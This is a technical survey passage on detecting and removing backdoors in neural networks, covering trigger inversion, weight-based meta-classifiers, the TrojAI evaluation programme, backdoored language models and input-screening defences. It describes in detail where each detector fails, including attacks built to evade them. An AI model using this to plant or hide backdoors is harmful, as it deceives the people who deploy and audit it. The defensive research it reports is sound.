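Neural Cleanse assumes that the attacker uses a small, fixed trigger, that only a few labels are targets, and that the trigger works on images of every class. Each assumption helps make one mask much smaller than the rest.

A large trigger can produce a mask as large as those of clean labels. On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect a white square larger than 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on the YouTube faces. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports a much lower limit for one network trained on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones.

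A trigger that covers the whole image may have a large mask even if it is hard to see. A pattern blended into a 32×32 image at 15% strength has a mask value of 0.15 at all 1,024 pixels, so its mask size is about 154, compared with 16 for a 4×4 sticker. Distortions such as WaNet cause a further problem because they move pixels already in the image. The new colour at each position depends on the original picture, whereas md adds the same colours to every image.

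The search has a similar problem with input-specific triggers. It looks for one mask and one pattern that work on nearly all the clean images, whereas the Input-Aware Dynamic attack uses a different pattern for each image.

If a trigger works only on cats, the search must still find a pattern that makes the model misclassify dogs, trucks and ships. The resulting mask may be no smaller than the one for a label without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues suggest running a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which worked in a test with one such backdoor on MNIST.

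Searching every pair of labels takes much longer as the number of labels grows. The ordinary search, which runs once per label, took 14.6 seconds per label on average on the YouTube network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. That network has about 1.6 million pairs of different labels, so searching them all at the same speed would take about nine months on the same graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggested that dividing the labels into groups could reduce the number of searches, but left the details to later work.

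They did speed up the ordinary search. Small masks usually stand out after a few steps, so they stopped all the searches early and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison. This took 1.3 hours and still found the target label. K-Arm, a later method from the TrojAI programme, also avoids a full search for every label. According to Reese and colleagues, it cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

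The method also fails when there are many target labels, because the outlier test needs most labels to be clean. Suppose five of the ten labels in the earlier example had masks of size 12 to 16, and the other five had masks of size 61 to 65. The median would fall to 38.5 and the median absolute deviation would rise to 24.5, so even the smallest mask would have an anomaly index of only 0.7. In practice, the test can fail even when most labels are clean. It worked with up to three target labels on MNIST, but became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels were targets. The search still recovered the triggers, so a person looking at the masks could have noticed them.

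The search can also find a natural feature of the target class instead of the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained a network to label any image with a yellow rectangle as "airplane". From random starting points, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and a wing-like shape the other 40%. When it found the wing-like shape, the mask for "airplane" might not be noticeably smaller than the masks for other classes.

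### Stimulating single neurons

Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with ABS, a method that uses the network's neurons to guide the search. They assumed that a network often learns a trigger as one strong feature, and that at least one neuron responds to it. Raising that neuron's activation should then produce the target label whatever the image shows.

ABS needs only one clean image per label. It passes an image through the network and varies the activation of one neuron while keeping the other activations in that layer fixed. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 20 on a picture of an airplane. If raising it to 70 makes "car" the highest-scoring label, and the same happens with pictures of frogs and ships, ABS marks the neuron as possibly compromised by the backdoor.

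Some neurons raise the scores of several labels because they respond to a feature that those classes share. ABS therefore measures how much a neuron raises each label's score on the image where the neuron has the least effect, then compares the largest increase with the second largest. It keeps the ten neurons with the largest gaps for the next step.

For each of these neurons, an optimisation algorithm searches for a small input change that activates the neuron while disturbing the rest of its layer as little as possible. This is usually difficult for an ordinary neuron, since neurons in the same layer respond to many of the same parts of an image. If the search succeeds, ABS tests the recovered trigger on clean images that it did not use in the search and measures the share that change to the target label.

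Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones. In almost every group of backdoored networks, the recovered triggers changed the classification of at least 90% of the test images, and the lowest result was 77%. ABS also worked when the trigger was an Instagram filter, which changes the pixels differently in every image. For these filters, it searched for a simple image transformation instead of a patch.

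The separation was less clear on CIFAR-10. For some clean networks, the recovered trigger changed the network's answer on 80% of the test images, compared with 90% for the weakest backdoored networks. These percentages come from only ten images, one for each label. Some of the triggers recovered from clean networks looked like antlers and made the network classify images as deer, the same natural weakness that Khaddaj and colleagues later described.

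Reese and colleagues give an example of how a defender might recognise a natural feature. Suppose putting Brian's nose on Alex's face makes a network identify Alex as Brian, and putting Alex's nose on Brian's face makes it identify Brian as Alex. The nose is then probably one of the features the network uses to tell them apart, whereas a planted trigger would not normally work in both directions.

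ABS still assumes that each target label has one trigger, that the trigger works on images of every class, and that a single neuron is enough to raise the target label's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced attack could spread the effect over several neurons, and that searching through groups of neurons would take much longer.

### Searching in feature space

Another way to handle complex triggers is to look for a pattern in the activations of an inner layer, often called feature space. A distortion may change the pixels of a cat image and a truck image in different ways, but the network must give both images the target label. The two changes may therefore have a similar effect in some inner layer.

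As Reese and colleagues describe it, FeatureRE uses the observation that triggered images lie on a hyperplane in feature space. A hyperplane is a flat slice through a space, such as all the points where one neuron has an activation of 5. Triggered images of a cat and a truck can differ in every other activation and still lie on the same hyperplane. FeatureRE therefore searches for an input change that moves images onto a common hyperplane, without requiring the pixels to change in the same way each time.

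*UNICORN* (2023) expresses a similar idea by writing the activations A of an inner layer as the sum of two parts:

A = A_c + A_b

A_c is the part associated with the trigger, and A_b is the part that reflects the image's ordinary content. When A_c is close to a particular set of values, the network outputs the target label whatever A_b is. UNICORN uses additional neural networks to convert images into a space where the trigger should behave like a patch, then searches for a mask in that space.

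These methods cover more kinds of trigger but can require a lot of computation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, note that UNICORN may need two additional networks for every label, or two for each of the 90 pairs of classes on CIFAR-10 if the trigger works on only one class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, report that the leading feature-space method was slow and relied too heavily on backdoor features being sharply different from ordinary ones. Their alternative changes the network's weights slightly to increase its errors, which tends to activate a backdoor if one is present.

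CEPA uses the inner layers of the suspect network and needs no additional ones. Each clean image x gets its own input change δ(x), but all the changes should have the same effect in feature space. If R(x) is the list of activations at an inner layer and p(x) is the probability the network gives to the suspected label, the search minimises the average of

−log p(x + δ(x)) + λ‖R(x + δ(x)) − R(x) − μ‖²

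over the clean images. The first term pushes each image towards the suspected label. The second measures how far the resulting shift in its activations is from μ, the average shift across all the images. A backdoor should produce a large average shift with little variation around it.

Suppose we record two neurons on two images. For one label, the activations shift by (8, 1) and (8, −1). The average shift is (8, 0), which has length 8, and each image's shift is only 1 away from it. For another label, the shifts are (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Their average is (1, 2), which has length about 2.2, and each image's shift is also about 2.2 away from it. The first label is much more suspicious, because the activations for both images shifted a long way in nearly the same direction.

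CEPA applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse to the length of the average shift and separately to the variation divided by that length. The next table gives the anomaly index of the target label for four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and the corresponding index for a clean network. The defender had ten clean images per class.

| Layer and measure | BadNets patch | WaNet distortion | Whole-image chessboard | Blended pattern | Clean network |
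|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, length | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| Layer 5, variation relative to length | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, length | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| Layer 13, variation relative to length | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

At layer 5, both measures detected all four triggers, including the three that cover the whole image. At layer 13, they missed the chessboard trigger, and one measure put the clean network slightly above the threshold of 2. Li and colleagues suggest checking several layers and reporting a backdoor if any score is high enough, but in this experiment that rule would have flagged the clean network too. Five networks are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

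The recovered shift captured a real feature of the backdoors. When the researchers searched for changes to new images that would produce the same shift, 81% to 93% of the changed images received the target label.

Detection took about two hours on CIFAR-10, where training the network took 20 minutes, and about 40 hours on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Searching in feature space doesn't require the trigger to be a small, fixed patch, but every label must still be searched. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) presents a detector that works on the same principle and reports that it compared favourably with a range of published defences against several kinds of attack.

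### Neural Cleanse against recent attacks

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test for new attacks. It detected most of the backdoored networks in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025). Against the whole-image trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), it gave anomaly indices of 0.96 and 1.12, well below the detection threshold.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP, a large network that matches images with text, after adapting them to particular classification tasks. The recovered triggers had an attack success rate above 99% on both clean and backdoored networks. This is expected because Neural Cleanse adjusts λ until nearly every image receives the suspected label.

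The mask sizes were more informative. The recovered mask's size was about 9,900 for the clean networks, 4,900 for networks with the WaNet distortion and 600 for those with a blended pattern. A whole-image trigger can therefore produce an unusually small mask, perhaps because the network responds to only part of the pattern. But mask sizes varied between the labels of clean networks, so a defender would need to know how much variation is normal before treating a small mask as evidence of a backdoor.

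## Judging a model from its weights, and the TrojAI tests

A defender can learn how much variation is normal by building a large collection of networks and comparing the suspect with them. The defender trains perhaps several hundred reference models, plants backdoors in about half, and describes each model by a list of numbers. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate the two groups from these lists. Researchers call it a meta-classifier because its inputs describe whole models. Given the suspect's numbers, it estimates the probability that the suspect has a backdoor.

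Preparing the reference models takes most of the work. Checking a suspect model can then be quick, because it does not require searching for a trigger under every label. The method assumes that the suspect resembles the reference models in its design, its task and the way a backdoor would change it.

### What to measure

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) presents Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which describes a model by its outputs. The method feeds the same inputs, called queries, to every reference model and joins each model's outputs into one list. Random queries might reveal little, so training adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together to make the outputs of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible. The defender then sends the finished queries to the suspect model and gives its outputs to the meta-classifier, without needing access to the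 suspect's weights.

Other methods use the weights directly. For each layer, the defender can record the smallest, largest and average weight, how spread out the weights are, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

A simpler test uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. In most common designs, these weights multiply features that are never negative. If a trigger must make the model predict "airplane" whatever else is in the image, training tends to raise the weights in the "airplane" row. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found this pattern in backdoored models and used an outlier test to detect it.

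Dixon's Q is one suitable test. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the full range. Suppose the rows of a five-class network add up to 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8. The gap is 1.6 and the range is 2.0, so Q is 0.8. If the largest sum were 1.4 instead, Q would be only 0.33. Natural variation differs between designs, so reference models still help in choosing the threshold. The reasoning applies only to triggers that work on images of every class.

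Comparing networks weight by weight is hard because neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the network's weights but not the function it computes. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore have little in common at any given position in the list of weights.

One solution is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Reese and colleagues report that, for networks trained from scratch, sorting raised a simple linear classifier's area under the curve (AUC) from 0.54 to 0.87 on MNIST networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on German traffic-sign networks. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

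Sorting made detection worse when developers had started from the same public models and trained them further. Those networks largely keep their original order, so sorting removes useful information. For one design in an image round of TrojAI, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.81.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency for the United States intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. During the programme, the test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

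In a typical detection round, the team divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set so that researchers could build detectors, and kept the other two hidden. Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software, which NIST ran on its own machines with no network connection, so nobody could inspect the hidden models by hand. Results appeared on a public leaderboard, which was also open to entrants from outside the programme.

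Teams could submit about twice a day, so they might gradually tune a detector to the test set without seeing it. The holdout set was there to catch this, since a detector tuned this way should do worse on models that were not used for the leaderboard scores.

The first rounds used pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon or a photo filter as the trigger. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour, and a model could have up to four triggers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, malware detection and language models. Other rounds used agents trained by trial and error, such as one that normally crossed a grid to reach a goal but walked into lava when the trigger was present.

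The published training sets also shrank, from 1,000 models in the first round to one clean model and one backdoored model in some later rounds. The smaller sets were meant to encourage more general detectors, and they made it much harder to train a meta-classifier.

At first, NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor, the penalty is 2.3, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting their numbers without getting better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. The programme eventually switched to AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

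### Weight analysis and trigger inversion compared

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in five rounds. Trigger inversion here includes related methods that reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
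| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Different teams built these detectors, so the gaps partly reflect how well each team carried out its idea. Neither approach was always better. Weight analysis also did well on some text models, with an AUC of 0.97 in a 2023 question-answering round.

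The two object-detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on its reference models. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, and a linear classifier on the weights scored 0.96. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and designs, and the same method scored 0.52, close to guessing. Another team's weight statistics scored 0.75, and trigger inversion scored 0.93.

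Weight analysis was usually much faster. One team's method checked all the models in a round on malicious PDF files in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. But the same team needed about 34 hours for the February 2023 object-detection round, where it extracted many more features. Unlike inversion, a meta-classifier gives the user a score but no trigger to test.

In practice, the two approaches overlap. TopoTrigger, an inversion method, recovers several possible triggers, then uses a trained classifier to predict from their shape, colour and effect whether the model has a backdoor. Its accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of models used to train the classifier grew tenfold, so it needed reference models too.

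### Language models

The perfect score in the language-model round came from a weakness in how attackers had planted the backdoors. Each trigger made the model produce one fixed sentence. A model trained to repeat a sentence tends to complete it once it has the first word, even without the trigger.

BAIT, a detector from the Purdue University team, uses this weakness to search for the attacker's output. It adds a candidate first token (a word or part of a word) to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks the model's probabilities for the next token. If the same continuation is highly probable after nearly all the prompts, BAIT extends it one token at a time. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds a long continuation with a high enough probability. A second team also scored 1.00, using a measure of how strongly a model had memorised particular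 sequences.

The round had only 12 test models. On a collection of 125 models, which also had fixed target sentences, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

NIST later trained language models with less predictable backdoors. With one kind, the model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product. It wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no single sentence to recover. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because they have so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

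### Overfitting and transfer

A detector can overfit by learning quirks of its training models that are unrelated to backdoors. NIST found clear signs of this in the February 2021 image round. One team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, test and holdout. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets. Each team examined had similar scores on the two hidden sets, so there was no sign that they had exploited repeated submissions.

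NIST also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two rounds. The best detectors from a team at the University of California, San Diego did well on models from the December 2020 round they were built for, but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's later detectors worked on more rounds than its earlier ones, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model by then.

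Combining detectors didn't reliably help. When NIST moved from the test set to the holdout set, cross-entropy changed by an average of 13% for the best single detectors and by 60% for one type of combined detector. The individual detectors often made similar mistakes, so combining them could reinforce an error.

A new domain usually required a new method. Scanners designed for image classification, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model when researchers adapted them to object detection, and the time limit was ten minutes. They were slow because an object detector proposes many boxes in each picture, so there are far more combinations of box and label to search. ODSCAN, a scanner designed for object detection, concentrates on the most promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds. Its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for the adapted scanners.

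Transfer was easier between closely related tasks. A detector trained on agents from one lava world had an AUC of 0.99 there and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a version with randomly placed lava. It measured how each agent's decisions responded to small changes in its observations. The backdoored agents in both worlds had learned to treat lava as desirable.

### Why large models are harder to judge

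A backdoor in a small network may require large changes to a few weights, because the network has little spare capacity. A large network can spread the same behaviour over many tiny changes, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. One TrojAI team found that its weight-based detector became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger kept fixed.

The team warned against reading too much into this result, because larger models have more features to measure, so the meta-classifier needs more reference models to avoid overfitting, and models of different sizes may also differ in design. Size also cannot explain every weak result. In a round on network traffic, where the models were much smaller than language models, weight statistics reached an AUC of only 0.72, and the best reported inversion result was 0.71.

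Reference models as large as a modern language model are expensive to train, and the meta-classifier is likely to need the most examples at that scale.

### Removing a backdoor

In its last year, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. NIST scored them by a measure called fidelity:

(share of the original ASR removed) × (share of the original clean accuracy kept)

Suppose a repair reduces ASR from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%. It has removed 80% of the attack and kept 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity is the fraction of accuracy kept. For language models, NIST replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

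In the image round, simple pruning, which removes some of the network's weights, had a fidelity of 0.52. The best method that Reese and colleagues describe in detail reached 0.94 by using a second network to correct the suspect network's activations as it ran. Triggers still succeeded about 7% of the time.

The language-model results were much worse. The entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, left an average ASR of 66%. Another entry reduced ASR to about 41%, but the repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

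NIST could measure the remaining ASR because it had planted the triggers, but an ordinary user doesn't know the trigger, so cannot run the same test. If the user searches the repaired model and finds nothing, the backdoor may be gone or the search may have missed it. This is why Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, even though some repairs greatly reduce the threat.

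### Natural trojans and false positives

Reese and colleagues call a weakness that nobody planted a natural trojan. For example, antlers push CIFAR-10 networks towards the label "deer". Networks can learn such shortcuts from their training data, for instance by associating grass with cows.

Such weaknesses seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet for natural counterparts of 20 known types of backdoor attack. It found 315, an average of more than five per model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

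Natural trojans caused many false positives in TrojAI. To reduce these, the test team tried to make its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, since an error-prone model can look as if it has a backdoor. Research teams also added their own filters. One filter, Ex-Ray, discards any recovered trigger that relies on the features that normally distinguish the two classes. It improved the accuracy of ABS by 17% to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

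But a trigger that Ex-Ray discards may still work. Suppose a scanner finds a small patch that makes an honestly trained network classify almost any image as a deer. This is a false positive for someone investigating whether the supplier tampered with the network, but it is still a real weakness if the network will be used in a security camera. TrojAI's detection scores measure only how well a scanner detects tampering, because NIST labelled each model by whether NIST had planted a backdoor in it.

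The chance that an alarm indicates a planted backdoor also depends on how common such backdoors are. About half of TrojAI's models had one, but the proportion in a public repository is probably far lower. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have planted backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It will flag 9 models with a planted backdoor and 999 without one. A user who took every alarm as proof of a planted backdoor would be wrong more than 99% of the time, though some of the 999 models might have natural trojans worth fixing.

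## Detecting triggered inputs while the model runs

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor can still use the model and check each input as it arrives. The attacker has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor, so the defender does not need to reconstruct it from the network's weights. Most of these checks change the input or the network and test whether the label stays the same, since a trigger usually affects the label more strongly than ordinary features do. Other checks examine a language model's activations or compare an answer with logical rules.

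A screening method's false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through.

### Blending the input with other images

If we blend a picture of a ship into a picture of a frog, a classifier should become less sure that it is looking at a frog. But if the frog has a sticker on it that makes the network answer "airplane", the network will probably still answer "airplane" after the blending. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a test with four steps:

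1. Choose N clean images at random and blend each one with a copy of the incoming image.
2. Run the blended images through the network and record the probability it gives to each class.
3. Compute the entropy of each set of probabilities, then take the average.
4. Reject the incoming image if the average is no higher than a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If p_i is the probability of class i, the entropy in bits is

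H = −(sum of p_i log₂ p_i over all classes)

Suppose there are ten classes and the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine. "Airplane" contributes 0.014 bits to the entropy and the other nine together contribute 0.098 bits, for a total of about 0.11 bits. If all ten classes had a probability of 0.1, the entropy would be 3.32 bits.

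STRIP averages the entropies of separate predictions, so it measures how unsure the network is about each blended image and does not directly measure whether the label changes. A network that was 99% sure of "3" for one blend and 99% sure of "8" for the next would have an average entropy of only 0.11 bits. The test therefore relies on blending to make the network uncertain about clean images.

The defender sets the threshold using clean images alone. Gao and colleagues assumed that the entropies of clean images follow a bell curve and placed the threshold so that a chosen share of them would fall below it. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean entropy was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation was 0.30. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a threshold of about 0.27, close to the 0.28 the researchers used.

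Each experiment used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. The table shows the results with the false rejection rate set at 1%.

| Images and trigger | Mean entropy of clean images | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart shape | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
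| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues summarise the false acceptance rate as below 1%, which is true on average but not for the square trigger on MNIST. The network's predictions on blended clean digits were still fairly confident, which left little room for a threshold to separate them from triggered inputs. Raising the false rejection rate to 3% reduced false acceptances to 0.75%. Even where the measured rate is 0%, the true rate could still be around 0.15%, because the test used only 2,000 images.

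STRIP worked on some triggers that Neural Cleanse handles poorly. It made no errors when the trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image, and it still worked when the researchers planted ten triggers, each with a different target label. When they made a small trigger 90% transparent, only 0.1% of triggered images went undetected, at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

STRIP assumes that the trigger works whatever else is in the image. A source-specific backdoor breaks this assumption because its trigger works only on images of certain classes, and blending in other pictures can hide the features of those classes. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropies of clean and triggered images still looked different, but a defender would have needed examples of triggered images to find a useful threshold, and STRIP assumes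 that the defender has none.

### Finding the region that controls the decision

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the part of the image that determines the label, then tests whether it has the same effect on other images. It finds this part with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that most increase a class's score. In an image of a face with a trigger in the corner, the heat map may cover both. SentiNet therefore also classifies separate pieces of the image to find other plausible classes, makes heat maps for those classes, and removes from the first map any areas that also appear in the others. This should leave the trigger without the face.

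SentiNet pastes the remaining region onto clean images and counts how many now receive the suspicious label. A large region could change the label by covering the original object, so the method also fills the same area with random noise and records the network's confidence. A trigger should change the label on many images, while noise in the same place should leave the network fairly confident. The defender measures both numbers for clean inputs, draws a curve around the usual results, and treats an input well outside the curve as an attack.

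The method does not depend on how the weakness got into the network. Chou and colleagues also used it against adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a network trained without a backdoor.

| Network and attack | Attacks detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, neuron-targeting backdoor | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs, BadNets flower sticker | 85.0% | 13.1% |
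| ImageNet, adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed adversarial patch on video | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates in the first three rows cover only images where the attack succeeded. Chou and colleagues think the road-sign results were worse because that network produced coarser heat maps, so the extracted region often included part of the sign.

SentiNet relies on the trigger being small, occupying one connected area and working on many images. It found both adversarial patches in 97.4% of the images that contained two, but the researchers still consider separated triggers a possible problem. Large triggers are harder to detect, and some partly transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image were missed while still fooling the model 90% of the time. A distortion such as WaNet leaves no distinct object for SentiNet to cut out, and an input-specific trigger may have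 no effect when pasted onto another image.

The researchers also tried to design patches that fooled both the classifier and the heat map. With the best compromise between the two goals, the patches fooled both only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the defence works against backdoors, because the patches targeted an honestly trained network, and a backdoor attacker may also be able to influence training.

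### Amplifying pixels

STRIP needs the network's probabilities, and SentiNet needs access to its inner layers. A customer of an online service may receive only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a test for this situation. They multiply every pixel by several numbers, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and ask the network to classify each brighter copy. The score is

(number of copies with the original label) / (number of copies)

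If four of the five copies keep the label, the score is 0.8. SCALE-UP rejects the image if the score is above a threshold.

In the researchers' experiments on backdoored networks, amplification lowered the average confidence in the original label much more for clean images than for triggered ones. Their mathematical explanation treats the network as a simpler kind of model and applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers usually poison far fewer examples than that, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

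Clean images from some classes keep their predicted labels under amplification more often than those from others. SCALE-UP can adjust for this if the defender has clean images from each class. The next table gives the AUC of STRIP and adjusted SCALE-UP for distinguishing triggered images from clean ones on CIFAR-10. The adjusted version used 100 clean images per class.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
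|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Physical trigger that can move or change appearance | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| Clean-label attack with a patch | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| Clean-label attack with a whole-image pattern | 0.671 | 0.830 |
| WaNet distortion | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| Input-specific hidden pattern | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP was slightly better on the BadNets patch but no better than guessing on the last two attacks. Three other detectors were also close to guessing on WaNet. Guo and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the assumption that a trigger is fixed or the same in every image. The comparison comes from SCALE-UP's own developers, and AUC does not show how many clean images a given threshold would reject. However, small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

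SCALE-UP assumes that the trigger survives amplification. Its AUC was above 0.93 for several patch sizes on Tiny ImageNet. An attack designed to defeat it reduced the AUC to 0.467 on CIFAR-10, although the resulting backdoor was much easier to disrupt with a little random noise.

Pixel values also have an upper limit. If the maximum is 1, multiplying pixels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 by 5 gives 0.5, 1 and 1, because the method caps the last value, and the second and third pixels become identical. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that this can cause both missed triggers and false alarms. A white trigger may vanish when the area around it also turns white, so the triggered image's predicted label changes and the method misses it. A clean image with only black and white pixels doesn't change, so it keeps its label and looks suspicious.

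### Amplifying the network instead

Hou and colleagues avoid this limit by amplifying some of the network's parameters. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which adjust the activations that pass through them. If z is an activation after the layer has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, the layer's output is

γz + β

where γ and β are numbers learned in training. Multiplying both by 1.5 makes the output 1.5 times as large, with no maximum to cut it off.

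The method, IBD-PSC, makes several copies of the network. It amplifies the last few normalisation layers in one copy and progressively more layers in the others, using clean images to decide how many layers to change. An input's score is the average probability that the copies give to the label the original network predicted. If three copies gave that label probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, the score would be about 0.97, which is suspicious. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 would give a score of only 0.43.

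Hou and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how activations are distributed, that enough amplification makes a backdoored network give the target label even to clean inputs. The network already gives triggered images that label, so their label does not change. For the same reason, clean images that belong to the target class should keep their label, so they could be the most likely false alarms.

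In tests on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, WaNet and a physical trigger, confidence stayed nearly constant for triggered images and fell for clean ones. In a network without a backdoor, confidence fell at almost the same rate for both. Hou and colleagues report that IBD-PSC was effective against 13 attacks. Unlike SCALE-UP, it requires the weights and some clean images. Many transformers use a different kind of normalisation, so the method would need adapting to work on them.

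### Removing suspicious words

Amplification has no direct equivalent for a sentence. Gao and colleagues suggested adapting STRIP to text by randomly replacing some words and checking whether the label stays the same, since most replacements would leave a one-word trigger in place.

ONION, which Fanchao Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for words that don't fit. It uses a separate language model to compute a text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. If the model gives every word in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For each word, ONION computes

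(perplexity of the whole text) − (perplexity without that word)

Suppose a review reads "the film was cf wonderful", where "cf" is the trigger. The perplexity might be 320 for the whole sentence, 60 without "cf" and 290 without "film". Each word's score is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, so "cf" would score 260 and "film" would score 30. With a threshold of 100, ONION would delete "cf" and send the remaining words to the classifier. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the defence rejected the whole review.

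ONION relies on the trigger being a word that makes the sentence less probable. It can miss a trigger that is a fluent sentence, because removing any one of that sentence's words usually makes the text less natural. Triggers based on synonyms, sentence structure or writing style may contain no odd word. Unusual names, spelling mistakes and technical terms can also make a sentence less probable, so ONION may delete words that matter for the classification. The defender can use clean text to find a threshold for deleting words that does little harm to accuracy.

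### The cost of checking every input

Screening inputs adds work to every prediction, whereas a model check happens once. On the traffic-sign network, STRIP could separate clean and triggered images using ten blends, which took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. SCALE-UP increased prediction time by only about 5%, because a graphics processor can handle the copies together. But with five copies, the network classifies six images instead of one, which could be a heavy load for a busy service. ONION calculates perplexity once for the full text and again with each word removed, so a 200-word review requires 201 calculations.

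SentiNet is much slower. Chou and colleagues estimated that it would add about 2.5 seconds per image, even assuming a faster implementation of one step than they used. They considered this delay acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for self-driving cars.

False rejections can also make a method impractical. A car camera that records 30 frames a second would produce a false alarm about every three seconds at a false rejection rate of 1%, if errors were independent. Combining several frames can help. In the SentiNet video test, a majority vote over ten frames would have classified the whole clean video correctly and still detected the attack. But this delays the decision and works only if the errors don't all occur together.

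An attacker may also be able to try again. If each triggered image had an independent 1.85% chance of getting past the detector, as in STRIP's worst result above, the attacker would need about 54 attempts on average. A defender who investigated repeated rejections might stop the attack sooner, and would have examples of the trigger to examine.

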